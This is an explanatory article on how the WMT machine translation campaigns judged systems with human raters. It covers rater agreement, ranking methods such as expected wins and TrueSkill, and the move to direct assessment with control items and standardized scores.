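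The hidden reference translation allows a rough estimate of how often raters clicked at random, which one example can't show. Someone choosing ranks at random would place the reference above or level with a machine output 60% of the time, whereas WMT10's raters did so about 96% of the time. Even if attentive raters never placed the reference below a machine output, random choices can't have made up more than about 10% of the judgments. At that rate, two raters who otherwise always agreed would disagree in about 12% of comparisons, well short of the 37% observed.

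This estimate does not cover raters who only skimmed. The reference was also shown at the top of the screen, so they could spot an exact copy of it among the outputs without reading the others closely.

The eye-tracking pilot measured skimming directly. Across 815 outputs, there were only three cases in which a rater skipped a substantial part of the text. One rater read about half of an output and gave it the lowest rank used on that screen, another skipped the end of the same output, and in the third case a rater skipped the last three words of a similarly bad sentence. In about 19 other cases, a rater skipped the last word or two, but the same ending had already appeared in an output higher up. The researchers concluded that skipped text could not explain any unreliability in these raters' judgments.

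The volunteers knew someone was recording their eye movements, so they were probably more careful than people working unobserved. The result is even weaker evidence about the paid workers of 2013, whose agreement on English–Czech was barely above chance.

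## Could unreliable judgments still rank the systems correctly?

A system's place in the WMT ranking depended on hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so the ranking could be right even if many individual judgments were wrong. Whether it was right depends on the kind of errors the raters made. Random errors favor one system on one sentence and its rival on the next, so they largely cancel out over a long test set. Collecting more judgments doesn't reduce systematic errors, which favor the same system every time, and only makes the wrong result look more certain.

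### From agreement to accuracy

A simple model shows how accurate raters can be when they often disagree. Suppose that one output in every pair really is better, that each rater picks it with probability q, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree if both are right, with probability q², or if both are wrong, with probability (1 − q)²:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Raters at WMT10 agreed on about 66% of comparisons, which implies that each rater picked the better output with a probability q of about 0.78. They hardly ever ranked a machine translation above the human one, which rules out the other solution, a q of about 0.22, where raters would usually pick the worse output. A majority of three such raters is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 88%, and a majority of five is right about 93% of the time.

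The model leaves out ties and generously assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. If raters instead all judged the same 32% of pairs correctly and guessed on the other 68%, they would still agree 66% of the time (0.32 + 0.68/2), but each rater would be right only 66% of the time. A majority vote wouldn't help, because the majority of three guesses is still a guess. These two cases are the extremes, so as long as raters do no worse than guessing on any pair, 66% agreement puts their average accuracy between 66% and 78%. Guesses are a problem for anyone learning from single items, but they do little harm to a ranking of systems because they favor neither system.

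### How many judgments it takes

Unreliable raters make the difference between two systems look smaller than it is. If system A has the better translation of 60% of the sentences and raters are right 78% of the time, A wins about 56% of comparisons (0.60 × 0.78 + 0.40 × 0.22). A is still ahead, but its lead is harder to distinguish from chance.

The table shows roughly how many untied comparisons it takes to detect a lead. It uses the conventional 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good systems and 80% chance of detecting a real one.

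| Share of comparisons the better system wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. In the example above, raters who never made mistakes would need about 200 comparisons to show that A is better, while raters who are right 78% of the time would need about 600. In this model the multiplier is 1 / (2 × agreement − 1), or about 3 when agreement is 66%. The expression in brackets is the raters' kappa when there are two equally likely outcomes, so halving kappa doubles the number of judgments needed. A campaign can therefore still rank the systems correctly despite random disagreement if it collects more judgments.

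WMT10 had far too few comparisons to separate some pairs of systems. For example, CU-TECTO beat CU-BOJAR in 37 of their 66 untied comparisons, or 56%. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 540 comparisons.

### Ties, opponents and other systematic errors

WMT's scoring had faults that would have distorted the ranking even if the raters had been perfectly reliable. The clearest was that in 2010 WMT counted ties as successes, which rewarded systems for resembling their rivals. CU-BOJAR, which used the same Moses toolkit as other entries, tied in 20.6% of its comparisons, while PC-TRANS, a commercial system its developers had tuned by hand over many years, tied in only 12.7%.

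Counting only wins has the opposite fault, because it treats every tie as a loss. The table compares both methods, for six of the English–Czech systems, with the score Bojar and colleagues (2011) recommended, which is wins divided by wins plus losses. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| System | Wins and ties | Wins only | Wins, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINEB | 70.4% | 49.1% | 62.4% |
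| CU-BOJAR | 65.6% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| UEDIN | 62.2% | 39.6% | 51.2% |
| PC-TRANS | 62.1% | 49.4% | 56.6% |
| CU-TECTO | 60.1% | 44.1% | 52.5% |
| EUROTRANS | 54.0% | 39.3% | 46.1% |

PC-TRANS ranks fourth of the six systems if ties count as successes and first if only wins count. If ties are ignored, it is practically level with CU-BOJAR. More judgments would not have fixed this discrepancy, because CU-BOJAR would still have received credit for its ties.

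A system's score also depended on which other systems it happened to be compared with. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) illustrates this with four systems whose true order is A, B, C, D. The better system wins every comparison, but some pairs are compared more often than others.

| System | Meetings with A | Meetings with B | Meetings with C | Meetings with D | Share of all comparisons won | Average share won per opponent |
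|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 40% | 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | 0% | 0% |

B always beats C, but ranking the systems by the share of all their comparisons that they won puts C above B. This is because B was compared with the unbeatable A three times and C only once. Averaging win rates over opponents, as in the last column, restores the correct order.

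The human reference was the hardest translation to beat at WMT10. English–German systems that appeared with it on a larger share of their screens tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.43), but the correlation was 0.34 for Spanish–English and only −0.11 across all languages. The direct effect was probably small. The reference appeared on roughly 19% to 26% of an English–German system's screens and was only one of the four translations the system was compared with there. Moving from one end of that range to the other would change the system's score by about one percentage point, which is still enough to reorder systems as close as UEDIN and PC-TRANS.

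Because the software drew the systems at random, differences in which systems each one was compared with should even out as the number of screens grows. But raters could skip screens, and the effects of skipping might not even out. Bojar and colleagues noticed that English–Czech systems with more judgments tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.56). They suggested that raters might have preferred screens with an obviously bad output, which are easier to rank. The correlation across all languages was only −0.09, and they left the question open.

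Raters can also consistently reward the wrong qualities. In another experiment that Bojar and colleagues describe, people read short machine-translated texts and answered three yes/no questions about each. The CU-TECTO system came first on this test. When a small group of raters ranked translations of the same texts using WMT's method, CU-TECTO was again among the lowest-scoring systems. The ranking was repeatable, but it did not identify the system that best helped people answer the questions.

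### Better ways to turn comparisons into a ranking

WMT began by ignoring ties. *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) reports that the organizers based the official 2012 ranking on the score Bojar and colleagues had recommended.

Lopez thought this was not enough, because the score still combined comparisons against different opponents, on different sentences and by different raters. He proposed looking for the ordering that contradicts the fewest judgments. For each pair of systems, his method subtracts losses from wins to get a margin. For each possible ordering, the total penalty is the sum of the margins for pairs in which the loser is placed above the winner, and the best ordering is the one with the smallest total. Computer scientists call finding it the minimum feedback arc set problem. The problem is very hard in general, but Lopez's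 program solved all 25 tasks he took from the 2010 and 2011 campaigns within a few minutes.

In 16 of the 25 tasks, the results contained cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ordering could satisfy every pair. Across all the tasks, Lopez's orderings had a total penalty of 396, compared with 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the score that ignores ties. He advised against adopting the score that ignores ties because it did little better than the official one, and he urged readers to be skeptical of WMT's published rankings.

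Cycles are a weaker objection than they seem. In the worst case, the 2010 French–English task, Lopez's best ordering contradicted the results for 24 pairs. Eleven of those pairs were decided by a single judgment and none by more than six, in a task with only about 28 comparisons per pair, including ties. Random error alone would produce many reversals of that size. A low penalty doesn't prove that an ordering is accurate either, because Lopez's method picks the ordering that minimizes the penalty.

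Koehn tested the methods on simulated campaigns, where he knew the correct order. He gave each system a random average quality from 0 to 10 and let the quality of its individual translations vary around that average. He then followed WMT's procedure, repeatedly drawing five systems at random and ranking their translations. He chose the amount of variation so that the simulated campaigns separated about as many pairs of systems as the real ones in 2012. The simulation had no ties, and he did not model raters' errors separately because he could not tell from the real data how much of the variation came from raters and how much from the systems.

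With 15 systems and 10,000 comparisons, the score that ignores ties put 13.2% of the pairs in the wrong order, and Lopez's method got 17.6% wrong. Lopez's method treats every margin as real, including those that arose by luck, whereas a score averages luck out over many opponents. The simulation may favor the scores, because each simulated system has a single average quality, so real cycles can't exist. Actual systems may have strengths that help against some rivals and not others.

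Koehn also tried the repair in the last column of the four-system example, which he called expected wins:

score(A) = average over opponents B of wins(A, B) / (wins(A, B) + losses(A, B))

Expected wins estimates the chance that a system beats a randomly chosen opponent. Its error rate was 13.1%, almost the same as that of the score that pools all opponents, so differences in the opponents each system faced seem to matter little with this much data. The number of judgments mattered far more. With 50,000 comparisons, both scores put only 6.4% of the pairs in the wrong order. WMT adopted expected wins in 2013.

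### Grouping systems that are too close to call

Any score produces a complete ranking, even when the differences between neighboring systems are due to chance. WMT had published significance tests for individual pairs, but Lopez pointed out that the 2011 results contained more than 2,000 of these tests, so even at an error rate of 1%, more than 20 would be wrong.

In 2013, WMT also adopted Koehn's method for showing the uncertainty in the ranking itself. The method draws a new dataset of the same size from the collected comparisons, allowing repeats, and ranks the systems on it. After 1,000 draws, it discards each system's 25 highest and 25 lowest ranks and reports the range that remains. It then groups systems with overlapping ranges into clusters, and WMT treats the systems in a cluster as tied.

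The table shows how the method performed in Koehn's simulation with 15 systems.

| Comparisons | Average width of rank range | Average number of clusters | True rank outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.4% |
| 30,000 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.3% |
| 50,000 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.1% |

The ranges missed the true rank less often than the expected 5%, although the method treats the ten comparisons from one screen as independent. Real campaigns have other dependencies that the simulation lacks, so their rank ranges may be too narrow. Lopez notes that raters judged consecutive sentences from the same document, and a system may be unusually good or bad on a particular document.

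Clusters can also hide clear differences. In Koehn's analysis of the 2012 French–English task, the top 14 systems form a single cluster because each one's rank range overlaps with a neighbor's. LIMSI, at the top, has a range of 1 to 3, and JHU, in 14th place, has a range of 12 to 14. These two systems are not tied, so the rank ranges are more informative than the clusters.

### Testing the rankings on new judgments

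*Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) argued that researchers had produced many rankings of WMT systems with little insight into which to trust, and it offered a framework for comparing the ranking methods on WMT's data. Hopkins and May treated the ranking as a Bayesian model, which estimates each system's unknown ability from the judgments. Because such a model also predicts the outcomes of comparisons, researchers can measure how well its predictions fit. Hopkins and May used perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to what raters chose.

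*Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organizers applied this idea in 2014. They fitted three models to a large set of comparisons and counted how many other comparisons each model predicted correctly. The most accurate was an adaptation of TrueSkill, an algorithm that Microsoft developed to match players in online games. TrueSkill assumes that each system has an underlying ability, and keeps an estimate of that ability and a measure of its uncertainty. An upset changes the estimates more than an expected result does. WMT used TrueSkill for its official rankings from 2014, and kept the resampling and clusters.

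Predicting unseen judgments is a fairer test than minimizing contradictions in the judgments already used, but it can't detect an error that all the raters share. For example, if raters consistently overvalue fluent translations, a model that reproduces this preference will predict their choices better than one that corrects for it.

### Did the rankings hold up?

The 2013 campaign shows that collecting many comparisons can make up for low agreement, at least in separating systems. Agreement between raters was the lowest in the series, but the organizers had almost ten times as many comparisons as the year before and could divide the systems into clusters that averaged about two systems each. The Spanish–English task had 12 systems in nine clusters. Systems in the middle of a ranking were still harder to separate, and one Russian–English cluster contained eight.

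English–Czech suggests that it takes more comparisons to separate systems when raters agree less. In 2012, about 22,000 comparisons divided 13 systems into six clusters. In 2013, after kappa between raters had fallen from 0.359 to 0.168, about 103,000 comparisons divided 12 systems into six clusters. The systems were different, so lower agreement may not fully explain why the extra comparisons didn't produce more clusters.

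A ranking can separate systems but put them in the wrong order, so an independent check is more useful for judging whether it is correct. In 2016, WMT also ran direct assessment for seven language pairs, in which paid workers scored one translation at a time. Bojar and colleagues (2016) compared the average scores with the official ranking scores, which were based on researchers' judgments. The correlations ranged from 0.920 for Romanian–English to 0.997 for Czech–English, even though Czech–English had the lowest rater agreement of any language pair in that year's ranking task, with a kappa of 0.244.

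One very poor system inflates the Czech–English correlation, but the correlation across the other five is still about 0.98. This is good evidence that the researchers' disagreements were mostly random with respect to the system ranking. It is weaker evidence that they ranked closely matched systems correctly. In Romanian–English, for example, JHU-PBMT came ahead of LIMSI in the official ranking but behind it in direct assessment. Both groups of raters also saw the same reference translations, so errors in those could have misled both groups in the same way.

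### The cost of comparing every pair

If each pair of systems needs about the same number of comparisons, the total a campaign needs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the systems roughly quadruples the comparisons.

Koehn's simulation supports this estimate. The table gives his approximate totals for separating 80% of the pairs at the 5% significance level, when quality varies as much as in his main tests.

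| Systems | Pairs | Comparisons needed | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10,000 | 670 |
| 8 | 28 | 20,000 | 710 |
| 10 | 45 | 40,000 | 890 |
| 12 | 66 | 60,000 | 910 |
| 15 | 105 | 80,000 | 760 |

The total number of comparisons needed rises eightfold from six systems to 15, while the number per pair changes little. The closest pairs need the most comparisons. Separating 90% of the pairs among 15 systems would take about 350,000 comparisons, more than four times as many as separating 80%.

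WMT collected only 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons per language pair in 2012, and Koehn recommended doubling or tripling that. Raters in 2016 took an average of 104 seconds to rank one set of outputs. If each ranking yields ten comparisons, collecting 80,000 for one language pair would take about 230 hours at that pace.

TrueSkill can reduce the number of judgments needed by concentrating new comparisons on systems whose estimated abilities are close, where another judgment is most informative. In 2016, the organizers still listed the difficulty of ranking many systems as an unsolved problem, along with low agreement and the time raters had to spend. They hoped that direct assessment would help. Under direct assessment, raters score each translation alone, so adding a system to the campaign adds only that system's translations to the work.

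## What is direct assessment, and why did WMT adopt it?

Direct assessment brought back numerical scoring, which WMT had abandoned. In 2006 and 2007, raters scored each translation from 1 to 5, and Bojar and colleagues recalled in their ten-year review that these scores were inconsistent and hard to combine. One rater's scores bunched near the top of the scale and another's near the bottom, so a 3 from one did not mean the same as a 3 from the other. Raters also complained that long, scrambled sentences were hard to score.

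Under direct assessment, raters again score translations one at a time, but on a much finer scale, with hidden checks on every rater and a correction for raters who are generally harsh or lenient. Yvette Graham, Timothy Baldwin, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel developed the method at the University of Melbourne. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues describe it in full in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* and argue that paid workers with no translation expertise can rank the systems.

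### One translation per screen

The rater sees a reference translation in gray and one system's output below it in black. They move a slider to show how strongly they agree that "the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the gray text". The slider starts in the middle and has marks at the midpoint and quarter points, but no numbers. The software records its final position as a score from 0 to 100. Raters cannot change an earlier score.

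When translations are shown one at a time, there are no other outputs on the screen to influence the score. In a ranking task, an average translation looks worse beside an excellent one and better beside a poor one. A score also records how good a translation is, whereas WMT's pairwise comparisons recorded only which of two translations was better.

Raters compare the output with a reference translation and never see the source, so they need to know only the target language. This greatly enlarges the pool of possible raters, but the method works only if the reference is correct, which it wasn't in the FCC example.

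Raters score fluency in separate batches, using the same slider but with no reference on the screen. A system can produce fluent text that has nothing to do with the source, so Graham and colleagues used fluency only to separate systems tied on adequacy. They displayed all text as images to make it harder for workers to automate the scoring, and to avoid prejudice, they did not tell workers that the text came from a machine.

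### The 100-item batch

Workers complete the task in batches of 100 items, 30 of which are there to check the rater.

| Items in the batch | Number | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| System outputs | 70 | Unknown; these scores rank the systems |
| Reference translations for ten of those outputs | 10 | Very high scores |
| Degraded versions of ten other outputs | 10 | Lower scores than the originals |
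| Exact repeats of ten further outputs | 10 | Roughly the same scores as before |

At least 40 other items separate the two members of each pair, so raters are unlikely to remember their first score. Each batch also contains roughly equal numbers of outputs from every system, so a harsh rater lowers all the systems' scores by about the same amount.

To make a degraded item for the adequacy task, the software deletes a run of words. It removes four words from a translation of 9 to 15 words, five from one of 16 to 20, and a fifth of the words from anything longer. For the fluency task, it copies two words from the translation into places where they don't belong.

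These control items need no expert answers. In 2013, WMT judged its paid workers by whether they agreed with the researchers' clear preferences. Direct assessment compares raters only with themselves, so someone who is much stricter than everyone else can still pass.

The test compares the drop in score from each original output to its degraded version with the change in score between the two showings of each repeated output. The drops should be larger than the changes if the rater is careful, but the two sets of differences will look alike if the rater clicks at random. Graham and colleagues compared the sets with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the differences by size and checks whether those from one set tend to rank higher than chance would explain. They kept a rater's scores only if the p-value was below 0.05.

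About 5% of people who click at random will pass this test. Under WMT's 2013 rule, about 37% of workers who ranked at random and saw ten controls would have passed.

The stricter test also rejects some honest raters. Someone who completes a single batch provides only ten differences of each kind, which may be too few to reach significance. In one English–Spanish evaluation, the 21 workers who passed had scored about 950 translations each on average, while the 24 who failed had scored about 330. Better workers may have stayed longer, but the amount of data probably mattered too. Graham and colleagues accepted that people could fail in good faith, so they refused payment only when a worker's answers were clearly automatic or extremely careless, such as low scores for reference translations that exactly matched the text above them.

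Passing the test shows that a rater notices when a fifth or more of a translation is missing, but not that they can tell two good translations apart, which is harder and matters more as systems improve.

Graham and colleagues ran a second check on the repeated items, testing whether a worker's first scores differed significantly from the later ones. This check removed nobody from the adequacy evaluation and only two workers from the fluency evaluation. It has little value as a filter because workers who click at random usually pass, since their average score is about the same both times.

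### Standardized scores

Raters who pass may still use the slider differently. To correct for this, Graham and colleagues convert each raw score into a standardized score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the raw score, m is the mean of all that rater's scores, and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

| Rater | Mean | Standard deviation | Raw score | Standardized score |
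|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 10 | 50 | +1.0 |
| Lenient | 75 | 5 | 77.5 | +0.5 |

The lenient rater's 77.5 is the higher raw score, but the strict rater's 50 is the stronger endorsement. The 50 is one standard deviation above the strict rater's average, while the 77.5 is only half a standard deviation above the lenient rater's average. A system's overall score is the mean of the standardized scores for its translations.

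Standardization relies on raters seeing translations of similar quality. If one rater happened to see mostly bad translations, their mean would be low because of the translations, and subtracting it would hide a real difference in quality. Balancing the systems within each batch mostly prevents this. It also leaves less to correct, since strict and lenient raters then affect all the systems about equally. In the English–Spanish evaluation, standardizing the scores moved one system up two places and otherwise changed the order very little.

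The formula corrects for differences in raters' averages and spreads, but not in the shapes of their score distributions. If one rater gives mostly high scores with a few very low ones, and another does the reverse, their standardized scores will still be skewed in opposite directions. The organizers had complained about this kind of skew in the old five-point scores.

### Agreement in the 2013 study

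Graham and colleagues first tested the slider on fluency judgments, comparing it with a five-point scale. Their 2013 study did not include ranking, so it cannot show whether raters agree more when they score translations than when they rank them.

Kappa measures agreement on categories, and two scores on a 100-point slider will rarely match exactly. So the researchers divided the slider's range into five, four or two categories before calculating agreement. For standardized scores, they used groups of equal size instead.

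| Slider scores compared | All workers | Workers who passed | All workers, standardized | Workers who passed, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, five categories | 0.496 | 0.647 | – | – |
| Same rater, four categories | 0.528 | 0.629 | – | – |
| Same rater, two categories | 0.704 | 0.800 | – | – |
| Different raters, five categories | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| Different raters, four categories | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.260 |
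| Different raters, two categories | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.510 | 0.475 |

Graham and colleagues summarized these results as gains in kappa of up to 0.101 within raters and 0.144 between raters. The first figure is the gain from filtering with four categories (0.528 to 0.629), although the gain with five categories was larger, about 0.15. The second is the combined gain from filtering and standardization with two categories (0.331 to 0.475).

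The slider did not improve agreement. On the ordinary five-point scale, kappa was 0.505 for the same rater and 0.160 for different raters, both slightly higher than for the unfiltered slider data with five categories. But the slider data let the researchers run their test and standardize the scores.

Filtering workers improved agreement within raters, and some of that improvement was automatic. The filtering test favors workers who score repeated items consistently, and same-rater kappa measures that consistency. Graham and colleagues had made a similar objection to WMT selecting workers who agreed with the researchers.

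Filtering alone barely raised agreement between raters, and most of the gain came from standardization. With two categories, agreement on standardized scores was higher among all workers (0.510) than among the 13.1% who passed the filter (0.475). Standardization raised agreement even without filtering, which Graham and colleagues cited as a reason to interpret agreement on standardized scores with caution.

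When two workers who had passed the test scored the same translation, their raw scores still differed by an average of 25 points. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would differ by an average of 33.

### Repeating the 2012 evaluation

To compare scoring directly with ranking, Graham and colleagues collected new scores for every system in WMT's 2012 Spanish–English and English–Spanish tasks. They gathered about 82,000 adequacy scores and 62,000 fluency scores on Mechanical Turk, and discarded about half.

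| Evaluation | Workers | Workers who passed | Share of scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English adequacy | 319 | 94 (29%) | 35% |
| Spanish–English fluency | 102 | 53 (52%) | 52% |
| English–Spanish adequacy | 45 | 21 (47%) | 71% |
| English–Spanish fluency | 37 | 21 (57%) | 64% |

The evaluation cost about $40 per system for each translation direction and each type of score. It was cheap partly because the pay was very low. Workers who passed took an average of 25.5 seconds per Spanish–English adequacy score, or 42 minutes per batch. They received $0.90 per batch, which is less than $1.30 an hour. The researchers had tried paying $1 or more, but found that this attracted more people trying to earn money with as little effort as possible.

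The new scores put the systems in much the same order as WMT's rankings had, but showed significant differences between many more pairs of systems. To make the comparison fairer, Graham and colleagues repeated the analysis using only as many scores as there were labels in WMT's official data, which was 475 per system for Spanish–English and 670 for English–Spanish. The table shows the share of system pairs with a significant difference.

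| Task and method | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English, ranking | 19.7% | 6.1% | None |
| Spanish–English, scores | 69.7% | 56.1% | 39.4% |
| English–Spanish, ranking | 16.4% | 5.5% | None |
| English–Spanish, scores | 65.5% | 52.7% | 41.8% |

Spanish–English had 12 systems and therefore 66 pairs. Ranking separated 13 of them at the 0.05 threshold and direct assessment separated 46.

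The choice of significance test explains part of this large difference. For the rankings, Graham and colleagues used a sign test, which counts how often one system beat the other. The labels were spread over 66 pairs of systems, so each pair had on the order of a hundred direct comparisons. Detecting a system that wins 55% of the time takes about 780 comparisons. For the scores, they used a Wilcoxon test that compared all 475 scores for one system with all 475 for the other, and they could reuse each system's scores when comparing it with every other system.

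Reusing scores in this way is an advantage of direct assessment, but the sign test made ranking look weaker than it was in practice. Expected wins and TrueSkill, which WMT adopted soon afterwards, don't rely on direct comparisons alone, so either would have used more of the information in the rankings.

The two methods also required different amounts of work for the same number of labels. The 50.9 seconds that Graham and colleagues reported for a ranking judgment in 2012 must cover a whole set of five outputs, although they concluded from it that scoring halved the time per translation. If it covered only one output, ranking a set would have taken more than four minutes, whereas raters in 2016 needed 104 seconds. On this reading, ranking took about 10 seconds per output, or 5 seconds per comparison. Direct assessment took 25.5 seconds per adequacy score, so raters who scored translations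 spent at least two and a half times as long on the same number of labels.

The raters and the filtering also differed. WMT's raters in 2012 included researchers, volunteers and paid workers, and they saw the source sentence. The new raters were all paid workers, who saw the reference but not the source. WMT had filtered its raters by checking them against expert answers, which cut its Spanish–English data from 1,633 labels per system to 475. Graham and colleagues had filtered theirs using degraded and repeated items.

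Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had themselves criticized WMT in a 2012 paper, *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, for changing several parts of its method at once in 2007. Agreement had risen, but nobody could tell which change was responsible. The comparison with the 2012 campaign has the same weakness, because it supports the new method as a whole without showing how much the slider, the filtering, the standardization or the different raters contributed.

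Direct assessment found a significant difference in 46 of the 66 system pairs at the 0.05 threshold, more than false positives can explain. Graham and colleagues chose the direction of each test after seeing which system was ahead, so two equally good systems had a 10% chance of appearing different. Even if the systems in every pair had been equally good, only about seven pairs would have appeared different. At the 0.001 threshold, 26 of the 46 differences remained significant.

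A significant difference can still favor the wrong system. If raters consistently gave higher scores to outputs that happened to use the reference's wording, collecting more scores would only make that preference more significant. The two methods disagreed about a few pairs. In the Spanish–English rankings, system D was significantly better than system B, but with the full set of new scores, the two were level on adequacy and B was significantly more fluent. For English–Spanish, three of WMT's significant differences did not reappear. Knowing which method was right about these systems would require an independent measure of quality.

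### Scores for individual translations

Random errors largely cancel out in a system's score, but not in the score for a single translation. WMT needed reliable judgments of single translations because it also tested automatic measures against the raters' comparisons, one sentence at a time.

Those comparisons often contradicted one another. In 2013, raters compared two systems' translations of one Czech sentence 12 times. They preferred the first system's translation four times and the second's twice, and called them equal six times. Because of these contradictions, even an ideal automatic measure could not have agreed with all the comparisons. In *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015) calculated that the highest possible correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the language pair.

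They proposed averaging several people's scores for each translation and ran an experiment to find how many scores were needed. They collected 40 usable scores for each of 280 Spanish–English translations, then repeated this in a second run. The table shows how closely the averages from the two runs correlated when both were based on the same number of scores.

| Scores per translation in each run | Correlation between the two runs |
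|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.41 means that single scores from one run explain only about 17% of the variation in single scores from the other. The researchers recommended averaging about 15 scores. In all four language pairs they tested, an average of that many scores from one run correlated at about 0.9 with the average of all the scores from the other.

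The recommendation is expensive to follow because many of the scores collected can't be used. Graham and colleagues needed about 64,000 scores to obtain 22,000 usable ones for Spanish–English, since the rest were for control items or came from workers who failed the test. At that rate, getting 15 usable scores for one translation requires collecting about 43.

These correlations measure how repeatable the averages are. Both runs used the same references and workers from the same marketplace, so an error in a reference would have affected both. The averages can therefore agree closely and still be wrong about a particular translation.

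### The trial at WMT16

Bojar and colleagues announced a trial of direct assessment in their slides for the 2015 campaign. The trial ran alongside the official ranking task in 2016 and covered translation into English from six languages and from English into Russian. It also included sentences longer than 30 words, which the ranking task left out.

Deleting words had shortened the degraded translations, so the organizers had the software replace a run of words with a random phrase from elsewhere in the reference document instead. They also simplified the test, which now compared each degraded item with its original and no longer used the repeated items to decide who passed.

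Of the 1,307 workers who scored adequacy, 735 (56%) passed. The organizers kept 168,000 of the 341,520 adequacy scores. Bojar and colleagues reported that 98% of the workers who passed showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for repeated items, but this is weak evidence of consistency for the reason given earlier.

WMT did not report kappa for direct assessment, because kappa does not suit scores on a 100-point scale. It therefore had no figure for the new method that it could compare with ten years of agreement figures for rankings. Instead of publishing a measure of rater agreement, it used a test to decide whose scores to keep.

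The trial's main result was that direct assessment closely matched the official rankings, with correlations of at least 0.920, so using it would have changed few of the official results.

The trial did not repeat the large gain in significant differences seen in the 2012 data. Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, a set of slides from the conference, reported that direct assessment separated almost as many pairs of systems as ranking did. She called the comparison unfair to direct assessment. The ranking task had gained 75% more comparisons by copying ranks across identical outputs, and the direct assessment trial did nothing similar. The two experiments leave it unclear how much more efficient direct assessment is than ranking.

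### Why WMT switched in 2017

WMT made direct assessment its official method for the translation task in 2017. Graham's slides gave three reasons for using it alone: it correlated highly with ranking, it seemed to take half the time or less, and paid workers could do all the scoring for translations into English.

The time estimate assumed that each research group ranked outputs for about eight hours per system it entered. Direct assessment would need about 500 scores per system, which Graham estimated would take two and a half hours, at half an hour per batch of 100. That figure leaves out the control items. Each batch has only 70 system outputs, so 500 scores would take about 3.6 hours. If half the scores came from workers who failed the test, as in 2016, the total would rise to about 7.3 hours, close to the time for ranking. The trial also kept an average of about 2,700 adequacy scores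 per system, so its high correlations do not show that 500 would be enough.

Even without saving much total time, direct assessment would greatly reduce the researchers' own work. They had spent more than 900 hours ranking translations in 2016, and paid workers could now do much of that work. For translation out of English, however, only Russian had enough workers in the news task, so researchers would still have to judge the other languages.

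Low agreement led Graham and her co-authors to develop direct assessment, and the organizers put it first in their 2016 list of unsolved problems. But the organizers did not give it as a reason when they were deciding what to do. The 2015 slides listed a direct measure of quality, a possibly simpler task, more significant differences and a cost that grows in proportion to the number of systems instead of its square. Graham's three reasons after the trial did not include better agreement either. Low agreement seems to have started the search for a new method, but WMT probably adopted direct assessment because of its cost and its close match with ranking.

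The researchers who developed direct assessment also hoped to measure progress from year to year. A ranking only compares systems within one campaign, so it can't show whether the winner is better than the previous one. Graham and colleagues had complained in 2012 that nobody was collecting data that would show whether machine translation had improved ten years later.

Standardized scores do not solve this problem, because they measure each translation against the average of what the rater saw. In 2016, the best Czech–English and Turkish–English systems had similar standardized scores, 0.207 and 0.163, but their average raw scores were 75.4 and 57.1. Similarly, if every system improved by the same amount from one year to the next, their standardized scores would not change. Raw scores could show the improvement, but they would also change if the new raters were stricter or more lenient. To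 separate the two effects, WMT would need the same raters to score translations from both earlier and new systems in each campaign.

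## Did direct assessment and rater standardization solve the problem?

Direct assessment and rater standardization solved only part of the problem. They ended the dispute over ties and let WMT correct for raters who were generally harsh or lenient. But they still assumed that raters would give fair credit to translations that differed from the reference, that every rater saw a similar mix of systems, and that raters could recognize a good translation. Researchers have since tested all three assumptions.

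### Does the reference translation bias raters?

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, argued that raters who see only a reference fail to give full credit to correct translations with different wording. They took 100 machine translations from Chinese into English, for which four teams of professionals had each written a reference. Four groups of five native English speakers, each group using a different reference, scored the same translations from 1 to 5 for how much of the reference's meaning they expressed. Five more raters compared the translations with the Chinese source. To make any bias easier to detect, the researchers chose translations that resembled some references much more than others.

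Mean kappa was 0.197 for two raters with the same reference, 0.163 for two with different references, and 0.190 for two with the source. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. For example, the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 when it was "However, not everything is up to you to decide". Fomicheva and Specia treat the references as equivalent, but "not everything" is a weaker claim than "all this", so the lower score may have been partly fair.

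Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed the result in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The four researchers, two of whom had helped develop direct assessment, found errors in how Fomicheva and Specia had calculated their confidence intervals. The corrected intervals for the same and different references overlapped. This removes the evidence for a difference in kappa but doesn't prove that there is none.

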